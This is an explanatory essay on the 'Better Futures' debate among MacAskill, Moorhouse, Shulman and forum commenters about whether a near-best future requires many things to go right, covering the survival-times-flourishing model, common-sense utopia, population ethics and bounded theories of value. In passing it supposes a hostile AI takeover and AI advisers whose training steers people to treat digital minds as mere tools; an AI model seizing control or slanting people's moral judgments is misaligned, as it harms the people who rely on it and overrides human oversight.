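# The fragility of value: does a near-best future need many things to go right, and where should effort go if it does?

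## What the fragility of value means and how futures are measured

The fragility of value is the idea that a good future depends on many separate things, so that getting one of them wrong can lose most of what the future might have been worth. Moral philosophers who study the very long run, meaning the centuries or possibly far longer that lie ahead if humanity survives its present dangers, want to know how good that future is likely to be and where people who hope to improve it should put their effort. In August 2025, a disagreement arose over how the answer to one question bears on the other.

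On 3 August 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very advanced AI, published "Better Futures", a series of essays all written or co-written by the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill introduced the series in the post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025). The series' thesis is that people who care about the long run have concentrated on preventing catastrophes such as human extinction, and should give comparable weight to improving the futures in which humanity survives. In the second essay, *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that even a rich, free and peaceful world could miss most of the value within reach, because the value of a future behaves like a product of many factors.

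Three days later, MacAskill and Moorhouse posted a summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm 2025; "finm" is Moorhouse's forum name), on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The researcher Carl Shulman commented on it on 10 August. He praised the series but objected that if value is that fragile, fixing one condition leaves many others wrong and the future is still an extreme failure. He concluded that more is at stake in worlds where things tend to turn out right. MacAskill replied the next day and agreed in part. Both state their positions as fractions of the best achievable future, and these fractions have an exact meaning.

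### The scale

Extinction has a value of 0. Forethought defines it as an outcome in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. A best feasible future has a value of 1 and is defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If ten thousand possible histories were drawn according to how likely they are and ranked from worst to best, a best feasible future would be about as good as the top one. It need not be perfect, or the best that physics allows. Futures worse than extinction have negative values.

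On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a best feasible future is worth 1, we can find the value of any other future, X, by comparing it with gambles between those two. Suppose the gamble is a coin toss that yields a best feasible future on heads and extinction on tails. X is worth more than 0.5 if having it for certain is better than the toss, and less than 0.5 if it is worse. The same method works with other odds. If X is exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, it is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0, or 0.3.

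Economists know this method from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used it to measure a person's preferences. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply it to a ranking of prospects by how good they are impartially, and the ranking has to meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
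- Continuity: in that same case, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison, at the same odds, does not change which side is better.

A ranking that meets all four conditions can be written as numbers. Choosing two of the numbers fixes the rest, much as setting water's freezing point at 0 and its boiling point at 100 fixes the Celsius scale.

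The scale does not apply to moral views that fail the conditions, such as those that treat some outcomes as impossible to compare or reject the notion of impartial goodness. MacAskill (2025) grants in a footnote to *Better Futures*, the one-volume edition of the series, that such views are not obviously unreasonable. The scale does apply to many views on which the rightness of an act depends on more than its results. In another footnote, MacAskill distinguishes hoping from choosing, since a person may judge a gamble to be the better prospect and still think it very wrong to take large risks on behalf of other people.

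A near-best future, which MacAskill and Moorhouse also call a "eutopia" (from the Greek for "good"), has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future. A mostly-great future has at least 50%. So a 60% chance of eutopia, with extinction otherwise, is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. Anyone who values a future below 0.5 must therefore judge this gamble better than a guarantee of that future, however pleasant life there would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they do not find this intuitively obvious. They also warn against reading much into the thresholds, since moving from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth as much as moving from 0.45 to 0.55.

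Both ends of the scale are a little imprecise. OscarD, a commenter on the forum summary, pointed out that humanity might end in violence and pain, or might dwindle gently over a million pleasant years, and that these can hardly both be worth 0. MacAskill agreed that the essay should at least have said "near-term extinction", and that an outcome worth exactly 0 needs a very specific description. OscarD also asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures, since on an extreme enough view most of the value could lie there. MacAskill responded to a diagram in the same comment but didn't answer this question. The second problem is more awkward than the first, because if some rare futures were worth far more than 1, "90% of the best feasible" would be a poor guide to how much is at stake.

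### Surviving and Flourishing

The series describes humanity's prospects with two numbers. Surviving (S) is the chance of avoiding a future with near-zero value this century, and Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The overall expected value of the future is roughly S × F.

MacAskill and Philip Trammell set out the model in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), where "near-zero" means within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Surviving therefore requires more than staying alive. If a hostile AI took over and all but guaranteed a nearly worthless future, that would count as a failure to survive, even if the future's value was not exactly zero. The model also assumes that Flourishing is positive. If the expected future were worse than extinction, raising the odds of reaching it would do harm.

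The main example comes from Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025). Suppose Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise that to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Perfecting the futures in which humanity survives, without changing the risk of catastrophe, would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

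In general the two gains are (1 − S) × F and S × (1 − F), and their ratio climbs quickly as Surviving rises and Flourishing falls. MacAskill and Trammell work through several pairs of values, from cautious to extreme:

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect Surviving | Gain from perfect Flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
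| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

Their own views lean towards the higher end, and they put the ratio at something like 100.

The ratio of 36 compares complete solutions to the two problems, and nobody has either one. Comparing a one-percentage-point increase in Surviving with one in Flourishing, from the same starting values, gives a ratio of 8. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in each problem, which gives 36 again, but the result depends heavily on which measure is chosen. The ratio also doesn't show how hard either kind of progress would be. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against the series' outlook, and claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark of priority".

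MacAskill describes a survival chance above 80% as a widely held view, but the 10% figure for Flourishing rests on the arguments that near-best futures are hard to reach. Suppose those arguments fail, and the expected value of the future, given survival, is 0.9. With Surviving still at 80%, perfect survival would add 0.18 and perfect flourishing 0.08, so survival would be more than twice as big a problem.

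Surviving and Flourishing may also be correlated. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. The averages are still 10% and 20%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, because those worlds face most of the risk. The expected value of the future they save is therefore 1.9% rather than 10%. On these figures, work on survival does about a fifth of the good it first seemed to do. They also mention a case that points the other way. If computing power can yield far more capability than anyone now knows, an AI takeover is more likely, but so is a very valuable future for those who prevent one. They think the first effect is stronger but call the matter debatable.

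### Yudkowsky, Carlsmith and the claim at issue

The phrase "value is fragile" predates this dispute, and writers have used it for different claims that are easy to confuse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future shaped by minds that do not inherit human morals reliably and in detail will contain almost nothing of worth. Yudkowsky accepts that a good future may be strange, and pictures success as a galaxy of incomprehensible beings with unimaginable pursuits.

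Yudkowsky argues by imagining minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one piece. A mind without boredom finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the feeling of discovery or love but does not care whether the feeling corresponds to anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it has helped nobody. A third makes real discoveries, but no one is there to enjoy them because it does not value conscious experience (Yudkowsky admits to not knowing whether such a mind is possible). On this account, some single omissions would be fatal, though not all. One objection is that a superintelligent mind would surely see its mistake, but Yudkowsky answers that it would not be making one by its own standards. Human boredom evolved in humans, and most minds built to maximise something would explore only as much as was efficient, then repeat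 the best option found.

In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith asks how widely this reasoning applies. Carlsmith takes from Katja Grace the point that the missing pieces in Yudkowsky's examples are rather special ways for values to be "slightly different". A claim about small differences in general needs a general argument, and the closest Carlsmith has seen is called "extremal Goodhart". According to this argument, two sets of values can agree well enough across familiar situations, but a very powerful agent searches a far larger range of possibilities for whatever scores highest on its own values, and the agreement may break down in that larger range. If it does, the option the agent chooses is no better by the other set of values than one picked at random.

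That argument applies to people as well as machines. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree on most everyday matters with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But if they controlled the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe of experience machines, an outcome Yudkowsky counts as a total loss. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that each person would regard everyone else's ideal future as worthless. Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion, and expects that a great many humans would create far better futures than that. The argument still lacks an explanation of when and why the everyday agreement breaks down.

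MacAskill and Shulman, by contrast, are arguing about how many conditions a near-best future has to meet. In their cases, decent people might make one wrong decision about how large the population should be, or about what rights to give digital minds, and never notice what was lost. Nobody needs to have inhuman values or the power to rebuild the universe. Yudkowsky's failed futures hold almost nothing of value, whereas Forethought also counts a happy society that scores 0.3 as a failure.

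A person can hold either view without the other. Someone might share all of Yudkowsky's fears about AI and still believe that humans, left in charge, would easily reach a near-best future. MacAskill allows that a society run by AI systems could also reach one if those systems arrived at the right moral view and acted on it, while Yudkowsky denies that every mind would develop human values. A demanding list of conditions does not by itself make success unlikely. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a near-best future to an island. A small island is easy to miss, but a ship with good navigation may still find it.

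### Small fractions of a large number

In April 2026 the forum devoted a week to the series, announced in Tremlett's *Better Futures Highlight Week* (2026), and Moorhouse took questions. One participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* expected future people to be so different from us that the future should count as neutral on average. In his answer, Moorhouse warned that the scale has a potential "missing mood". A future worth only a minute fraction of the best feasible one might be far from barren, even though that description makes it sound so. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed could still achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, and the joy, freedom and discovery in it would be real.

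The warning also applies to the definition of Surviving. On a moral view where value is proportional to the resources a civilisation puts to good use, a joyful society that never left the solar system could score well below 0.001. If some event made that outcome permanent this century, it would count in the model as a failure to survive, just as extinction would.

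## Common-sense utopia: can a free, rich and happy world miss most of what is possible?

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse test their claim about near-best futures on a world that sounds wonderful, which they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them very happy. They can do almost anything that does not harm others, and they choose among many cultures and communities. Science advances without endangering anyone, and bargaining has replaced war. Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. The society stays within the solar system. Someone who holds the view that MacAskill and Moorhouse call "easygoing liberalism", that abundance and personal freedom are basically enough, would consider this world at least mostly great.

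In the forum summary, MacAskill and finm compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction in a few hundred years. Their intuitions strongly favour the utopia, but they conclude that these intuitions are mistaken. Refusing the gamble only commits someone to valuing common-sense utopia above 0.1, whereas easygoing liberalism needs a value of at least 0.5. A person could refuse the gamble, accept a coin toss between the same two outcomes, and agree that the utopia misses most of what is possible.

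The intuition conflicts much more sharply with moral views on which a good society twice the size is twice as good. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, hosted by Tremlett (2025), MacAskill gave the example of a similar utopia that lasts until the Sun's red giant phase ends, in about five billion years. Humanity could in principle reach around 10^22 stars, so a civilisation could be more than 10^22 times as large. A classical utilitarian would then have to prefer a one in 10^22 chance of an ideal society around all those stars, with extinction otherwise, to the certain utopia. MacAskill called this the most troubling problem for classical utilitarianism. Tiny probabilities are only part of the problem, since it also seems wrong to give up the utopia for a 10% chance of one 20 times the size, even though this doubles the expected size.

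Lukas Gloor, another participant, found the utopia appealing partly because it gives people who already exist a future. That could distort the thought experiment, because someone may refuse the gamble to keep everyone now alive from dying and still think that a vast civilisation would be enormously better than a small one. The forum version, in which extinction is a few hundred years away, only partly removes this worry, since people in the utopia might live far longer than we do.

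### Errors that people do not notice

MacAskill and Moorhouse's first argument against the intuition is that a single flaw can remove much of a future's value without anyone in it noticing. They first point out that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid social rank. These arrangements grew out of moral beliefs rather than scarcity, and often even the victims did not see that they were wrong.

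They think the present is no exception. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and their suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing from modern progress. People who care little about animals can usually point to some other catastrophe. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases, and many religious believers see a world where most people follow the wrong faith. To consider the present catastrophic in this sense, these people need only believe that the world has lost a significant fraction of the value it could have had, not that it is worse than extinction or getting worse.

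These examples are good evidence that large moral errors are common and hard for the people making them to notice. They are weaker evidence about common-sense utopia, which by definition has already dealt with war, environmental damage and nearly all animal suffering. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this in a footnote, where they imagine a patient who is content apart from chronic pain, for which doctors find a cure. The patient's life is far from ideal before treatment, but a nearly ideal life is easy to reach. Perhaps humanity is in the same position, and more wealth and knowledge would fix most of what is wrong. To answer this objection, they need examples of flaws that would persist in a rich and free world.

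### Four decisions without a safe option

One such flaw concerns how many people there should be. Suppose the same resources could support either 1,000 billion people with a lifetime welfare of 10 each, or 100 billion people with a welfare of 40 each. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare, so the large population is worth 10,000 and the small one 4,000. Choosing the small one gives up 60% of the value. On a critical-level view, each life contributes its welfare minus some positive threshold, so a life below the threshold subtracts value. With a threshold of 12, the small population is worth 2,800 and the large one −2,000, which is worse than no population at all.

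The length of lives creates a similar conflict. If each extra year adds less to a life than the year before, then on the total view many short lives are better than a few very long ones. On a critical-level view, very short lives may each fall below the threshold and make the world worse, even if they are happy. The people in common-sense utopia might never notice an error of this kind, because a larger society would not necessarily make any of them better off, so they would have little reason to want one.

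A second decision is what rights to give digital minds. Common-sense utopia already rules out most of their suffering, but if humans owned them like any other software, they could still be far worse off than they might have been. A digital mind could die whenever someone stopped running it or altered it enough, so if death is bad in itself, this harm could occur on an enormous scale. Owning a being with moral status may also be wrong even if the being enjoys its life and wants to do its work. But digital minds could multiply much faster than humans, so if they had full rights, they could soon hold most of the votes and end up controlling most of society. For anyone who thinks human values have a special importance, almost everything worthwhile might then be lost. Legal protection without the vote is a possible compromise, but it would keep an inequality that some people consider unjust in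 itself.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why a society might choose badly here. People might hold the wrong moral beliefs, or hold the right ones but not care. They might convince themselves that digital minds are mere tools, perhaps with help from AI advisers whose training encouraged that conclusion. Those who understood the issue might also lose to a majority who did not.

A third difficulty is that people disagree about what wellbeing is. Hedonists think that only the quality of conscious experience matters to how well a life goes. Others think that knowledge, friendship and beauty matter too, and a third group thinks that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. At present all three theories support similar choices, because money, health and education usually help people on any of these accounts. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the theories to curves that pass through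 the same few points and then diverge widely. A civilisation that could design new kinds of minds would face choices on which the theories disagree sharply. It could fill the future with machines that feel constant bliss but never learn, choose or befriend anyone, and for those who value such things almost everything would be missing. If experience is all that matters, though, a civilisation of artists, explorers and close friends might waste most of its resources.

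The artists and explorers are happy too, so the hedonist's complaint is that their world wastes resources. This complaint is persuasive only if machines could produce far more happiness from the same resources and the extra happiness would make the world much more valuable. Someone who thinks that common-sense utopia already contains nearly as much value as any world could will not find it persuasive. In this case, then, the argument from hidden flaws depends on the theory of value that MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss in their second argument.

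The fourth decision is who gets the resources of space. The earliest settlers may take almost everything humanity can ever reach, and they might hold it permanently if star systems are easy to defend. Letting people keep whatever they reach first could leave most of the universe to the few who were keenest to grab it. Equal shares for everyone alive at the time would avoid that, but many shares might go to people who had no use for them, squandered them or used them to do harm. Some environmentalists, and some people who give special weight to preventing suffering, might instead want to keep most of the reachable universe as a permanent nature reserve. Anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than barren rock would see that as losing nearly all the value that was possible.

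MacAskill and Moorhouse list many more possible errors. A liberal society might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs. It might fill the future with identical copies of one excellent life when variety matters, or tolerate suffering that should have weighed far more heavily. The first generation able to do so might make its unreflective values permanent. And people might discount the future when they should not. Suppose they discount each year after 2100 by 2%, and can make one year better at the cost of making every year from 2300 onwards worse by half that amount, for a million years. By their reckoning the losses come to about half the gain. Without discounting, the losses are roughly 500,000 times the gain. (MacAskill and Moorhouse's own version of this example starts the losses in 2250, but at 2% those would slightly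 outweigh the gain.)

Because there are so many ways to fail, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest thinking of the future's value as a product of factors, in which one bad score ruins the result. The list of possible failures shows that nobody who is unsure which moral view is correct can be confident that a policy on population or digital minds is harmless. It does not by itself show that failure is likely, because a future has to do well only by the correct moral view, if there is one, and it can do that while appalling people who hold other views. MacAskill and Moorhouse also admit that too much fear of moral error could make a society meddlesome and paranoid.

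The contentment of people in common-sense utopia would not show that their world was close to the best possible either. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people expect one more achievement to make life nearly perfect, then get it and find plenty of room for improvement. People may likewise overestimate how close they are to a near-best future. They might also never feel that anything was missing, particularly if they could engineer their own and their children's preferences to suit the world they had.

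### When value grows with resources

The second argument surveys theories of value. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view fussy if mostly-great futures are very unlikely on that view (say, below 1% likely). The more likely such futures are, the more easygoing the view. These probabilities assume that humanity survives, and that nobody tries harder than people do today to work out what is best and bring it about.

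On linear views, such as total utilitarianism, value rises in proportion to the resources a civilisation puts to good use. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value if nobody put the other galaxies to very good use. Common-sense utopia, with one star out of 10^22, would achieve far less.

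Reaching all those galaxies would not be enough, because some uses of matter and energy probably produce much more value than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the distribution of value to be fat-tailed, with a few uses far exceeding the rest, as happens with personal wealth or the popularity of books. Part of their evidence comes from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss connected with his epilepsy. In a survey by Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

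In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi end up agnostic about a stronger claim, that the best use of resources produces over a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use. They deny that the claim follows from the fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, because nearly all arrangements also fail to be a working car, yet General Motors makes cars. Research on perception counts against the claim, since sensations of light, sound and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount of sensation.

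They also suggest a thought experiment in which you choose between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best experience any being could have, followed by no net happiness or suffering for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about one part in 1,200 of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option is in effect denying that the best possible experience is 1,200 times as good as the best human ones. MacAskill and Assadi think the first option is either better or not clearly worse, but they warn that human imagination may be a poor guide. An animal can lose everything in a few minutes of danger but can't gain anything comparable in the same time, so natural selection favoured terrible pain more strongly than rapturous joy. Other kinds of minds might not share that imbalance.

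Their agnosticism does little to help the case for common-sense utopia. On a linear view, a universe-wide civilisation scores below 0.5 if its typical use of resources is less than half as good as the best use. The difference need not be a thousandfold. Even if every use were equally good, a society around one star would still leave almost all resources unused.

Caring about average wellbeing instead of the total does not necessarily avoid this result. OscarD, a participant in Tremlett's symposium, suggested that good futures are more likely to be nearly optimal for an average utilitarian. MacAskill responded by imagining a being whose wellbeing keeps growing in proportion to the resources it receives. If that being received everything, average wellbeing would also rise in proportion to resources. Tyler John, another participant, added that value could grow faster than resources for people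 who think the arrangement of the whole matters in itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider views on which value grows faster than resources very implausible, and such views would be even fussier.

### A ceiling on the value of the universe

Someone who finds linear views too extreme can say that value has a ceiling, so that extra resources matter less and less as a civilisation approaches it. Intuitions about utopia are one reason to believe this. Another, which the philosopher Andreas Mogensen mentioned in the symposium, is that the most natural way of extending expected utility theory to gambles with infinitely many outcomes requires value to have a limit. MacAskill agreed, but such a limit could be anywhere. Mogensen also noted that value might level off only far above anything we have now, in which case common-sense utopia could still be close to the bottom of the scale.

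Easygoing liberals therefore need a low ceiling on value. MacAskill thinks they can have one, because people who believe in a ceiling mostly do so on the basis of common sense, and by common-sense standards a utopia in the solar system is more than halfway to it. John objected that it would be strange if a trillion people were good and any more added nothing. David Manheim, who also took part, suggested that a ceiling could arise if duplicates of the same life add little, since a limited number of different lives might then exhaust most of what is valuable.

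It also matters what the ceiling applies to, and the most natural choice is the universe as a whole. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of everything good in the universe is T/(T + 1), where T is the total amount of good, so the value can never exceed 1. If humanity is alone, producing 10 units of good gives a value of 0.909 and producing 20 gives 0.952, so doubling our contribution barely matters. But if alien civilisations already account for a million units, our first 10 units raise the value by about 10 trillionths and 20 units raise it by about 20 trillionths, so doubling our contribution doubles the difference we make. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, and in a very large universe humanity's contribution covers only a short stretch. A view that caps the value of the whole universe is therefore linear in practice, and fussy for the same reasons.

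Philosophers have proved more general results of this kind. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that many theories on which the value of a world is not simply the sum of its parts come to agree with theories on which it is, if our choices leave a large enough background population unaffected. The first theorem in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* concerns average utilitarianism. Suppose the background consists of Z people with average welfare c, and we add n people with average welfare x. The new average is

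c + n(x − c)/(Z + n).

When Z is much larger than n, our choice hardly changes the denominator, so only n(x − c) matters. A critical-level view with a threshold of c would rank the options the same way.

Given the two populations in the earlier example, an average utilitarian would normally choose the 100 billion people with a welfare of 40 over the 1,000 billion with a welfare of 10. But if there is a background population of more than 2,000 billion with an average welfare of 5, adding the larger group produces the higher overall average.

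This result depends on the size of the background. MacAskill and Moorhouse think alien civilisations very probably exist somewhere, because the universe is much larger than the part we can observe and may be infinite. If humanity is nearly alone, a low ceiling would make a practical difference again. MacAskill and Assadi find it absurd that the value of ancient societies or distant aliens should affect what is best to do today, as it does on any view that puts a ceiling on the total value of the universe.

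### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

The remaining possibility is to put the ceiling on the difference humanity makes and ignore how much good exists elsewhere. Common-sense utopia could then come close to the ceiling however many aliens there are. But views that focus on making a difference have a serious drawback. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) shows that a natural way of combining this focus with risk aversion leads people to prefer options that are plainly worse for the world.

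For example, suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. Option A adds 1 in both cases, so the universe ends up worth 1 or 11. Option B adds 12 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 8 if it is worth 10, so the universe ends up worth 12 or 2. B is clearly better, because an even chance of 2 or 12 beats an even chance of 1 or 11. But someone who dislikes risk and cares about the difference they make compares a certain gain of 1 with a gamble between gaining 12 and losing 8, and may well choose A. The forum post *Better difference-making views* proposes fixes, but under most of them, how two options compare can depend on whether a third is available.

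Even if such repairs succeed, much depends on how the theory combines good things with bad ones. A theory with separate aggregation applies one curve to the total good and another to the total bad, then adds the results. A theory with joint aggregation subtracts the bad from the good, then applies a single curve to the difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a world with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to one with 5 units of good and no bad. The table uses the curve from the previous example, x/(x + 1), with a unit of bad counting as much as a unit of good.

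| World | Separate aggregation | Joint aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 5 good, 0 bad | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

The extra good easily outweighs the single unit of bad under joint aggregation, but under separate aggregation the bad far outweighs the extra good, because the good is already near its ceiling and the first unit of bad falls on the steepest part of the curve.

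The effect is extreme on a cosmic scale. If one unit is what a single star system can produce, common-sense utopia scores 1/2 and is only just mostly great. Under separate aggregation, a civilisation that fills all 10^22 reachable stars with good things, except for one star system filled with bad ones, scores almost exactly 1 for the good and −1/2 for the bad. Its total is very slightly below 0.5, so this almost flawless civilisation is not mostly great. The same fraction of global wealth, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent. If bad things matter more than good ones, as many people believe, an even smaller amount of bad would be enough to stop the civilisation being mostly great.

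MacAskill and Moorhouse think separate aggregation is the more natural approach, but OscarD disagrees. In the thread on the forum summary, OscarD asked whether the units should be moments, whole lives, galaxies or something else. If we count moments, every headache in a happy life counts as a bad. If we count lives, a happy life with headaches counts only as a good, and if we count galaxies, a few miserable lives in a happy galaxy are not counted as bads. The figure of one part in 10^22 therefore depends on a choice of unit that MacAskill and Moorhouse do not defend in detail.

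Joint aggregation avoids the problem of units and is easygoing, but MacAskill and Moorhouse raise what they call the "scale-tipping" objection. Suppose a future contains a million galaxies of bad things and just enough galaxies of good things to balance them. The net amount is zero, so this future is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star raises the net amount to 1, which scores 1/2 in the example and makes the future mostly-great. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it hard to believe that a change affecting one star among millions of galaxies could make this difference.

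Their other objection is that such a view may favour extinction. There seems to be no limit to how bad a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain, and find it plausible that a hell ten times as large would be ten times as bad. Suppose a technology would either bring the smaller hell to a painless end before it began or make it ten times as large. If so, it would be worth using only if the painless end was more than 90% likely. If badness had a limit and the smaller hell was already close to it, even a very small chance of a painless end would justify using the technology, which seems badly wrong.

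If badness has no limit and goodness has a low one, a reachable universe optimised for suffering would be over 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who holds this view and gives that outcome a probability above about one in 10^22 must judge that humanity's survival has negative expected value.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the forum summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, doubts that the far future would hold vast numbers of lives not worth living, except where someone creates suffering to threaten altruists, because people who preferred death could end their lives. But this objection avoids the conclusion only if the probability of vast numbers of such lives is below one in 10^22, and nobody can be that confident about the far future. A better reply, in a footnote to the Forethought essay, is that human extinction could make matters worse if aliens would settle our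 part of the universe after we were gone and would be more likely than humans to fill it with suffering.

### OscarD's alternative

In the same thread, OscarD proposed an easygoing theory that avoids scale tipping. On this theory, a world's value is its average welfare multiplied by a function of its population that rises more and more slowly. When average welfare is negative, the function rises in a straight line, so more misery is always proportionally worse. If good and bad lives balance across a million galaxies, average welfare is zero. Adding one happy solar system barely changes the average, so the world's value barely changes either.

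MacAskill replied that this is the simplest kind of variable-value view, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng originally proposed, with a straight line added for negative worlds. He agreed that it avoids scale tipping but saw three other problems. The theory has to apply only to the difference humanity makes, because otherwise it is linear in practice. Under it, the value of one part of the world depends on what happens in unrelated parts, and near-term extinction would probably have a very positive expected value. OscarD accepted that these were important weaknesses and said they were part of the reason for preferring the total view.

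The proposal may also be less easygoing than it appears. It limits how much value extra people can add, but it doesn't limit average welfare. If a later civilisation could create minds whose lives went ten times as well as the best human lives, a world of such minds would be worth at least ten times as much as a common-sense utopia with the same number of people, and the utopia would score no more than 0.1. To conclude that the utopia is mostly great, OscarD would also have to assume that lives cannot go much better than they do there.

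### Views outside the survey

The survey, like the scale it relies on, covers only theories that can rank every pair of prospects. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a very substantive assumption that needs more work. The labels "fussy" and "easygoing" don't apply to someone who thinks that common-sense utopia and a civilisation of a billion galaxies are not comparable. MacAskill and Moorhouse also set aside the possibility that a utilitarian should pursue infinite value, or bargain with distant civilisations, instead of making the best use of the galaxies within reach.

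A more familiar omission is the view that we should make people happy but have no reason to create more happy people. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, defended a version of it in Tremlett's symposium. If St Jules is right, the small population of common-sense utopia is no loss, because nobody is worse off for never having existed. Mogensen answered with an argument that he thinks came from Teruji Thomas. He compares four outcomes, where the numbers are people's welfare and a dash means that the person never exists.

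| Person | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Third | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | – | 2 | – | – |

B seems clearly better than A, since it has two lives worth living instead of one that isn't. B and C have the same number of people at the same welfare levels, so they are equally good. C and D have the same people, and total welfare is 9 in both, so D is as good as C. (Mogensen says that D is better, but the argument works if they are equal.) D is therefore as good as B, and so better than A. But D only adds a happy person to A, and if adding happy people is neutral, D cannot be better than A. Mogensen concludes that adding happy people is not neutral.

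St Jules found the example compelling, but took it as a reason to doubt that there is a single ranking of outcomes from better to worse. He thinks ethics should start from what is better or worse for particular individuals and then manage the conflicts between them. Without a single ranking, most of the second argument no longer applies, and a small utopia need not be a failure. Flaws that harm people who do exist would still matter. St Jules cares a great deal about how well future lives go, so on his view a society that mistreated its digital minds could still be a moral disaster.

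## A future whose value is the product of many factors

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a future's value is the product of many factors, in which case a single moral error could remove most of it. If each error removed only a little value, a society could make several and still be mostly great. A footnote to their Forethought essay lists six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. If the 0.03 were 0.90 instead, the product would be about 0.64.

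MacAskill and Moorhouse turn this idea into a toy model with N factors. The model draws each factor's score independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so each score has an expected value of 0.5. The expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values, so the expected value of the future is 2^-N, which halves with each added factor.

For five factors, MacAskill and Moorhouse report an expected value of about 0.03, a 75th percentile of 0.034 and a 99.9th percentile of 0.48. Three quarters of futures therefore achieve less than 4% of what perfect scores would give. For three factors, they picture the scores as the side lengths of a box inside a cube with sides of length 1. They note that the box is much less than 50% likely to fill more than half the cube (the chance is about 3%).

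### Five, ten and thirty-three factors

Logarithms give the rest of the distribution. For a single score U, the chance that −ln U is greater than t is the chance that U is less than e^-t, which is simply e^-t. So −ln U follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so for a future with value V,

−ln V = (−ln U₁) + (−ln U₂) + … + (−ln U_N).

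A sum of N independent quantities of this kind follows a Gamma(N, 1) distribution, and any statistics package can calculate its percentiles. For five factors, the median future is worth about 0.009, less than a third of the expected value, because a few very good futures raise the average.

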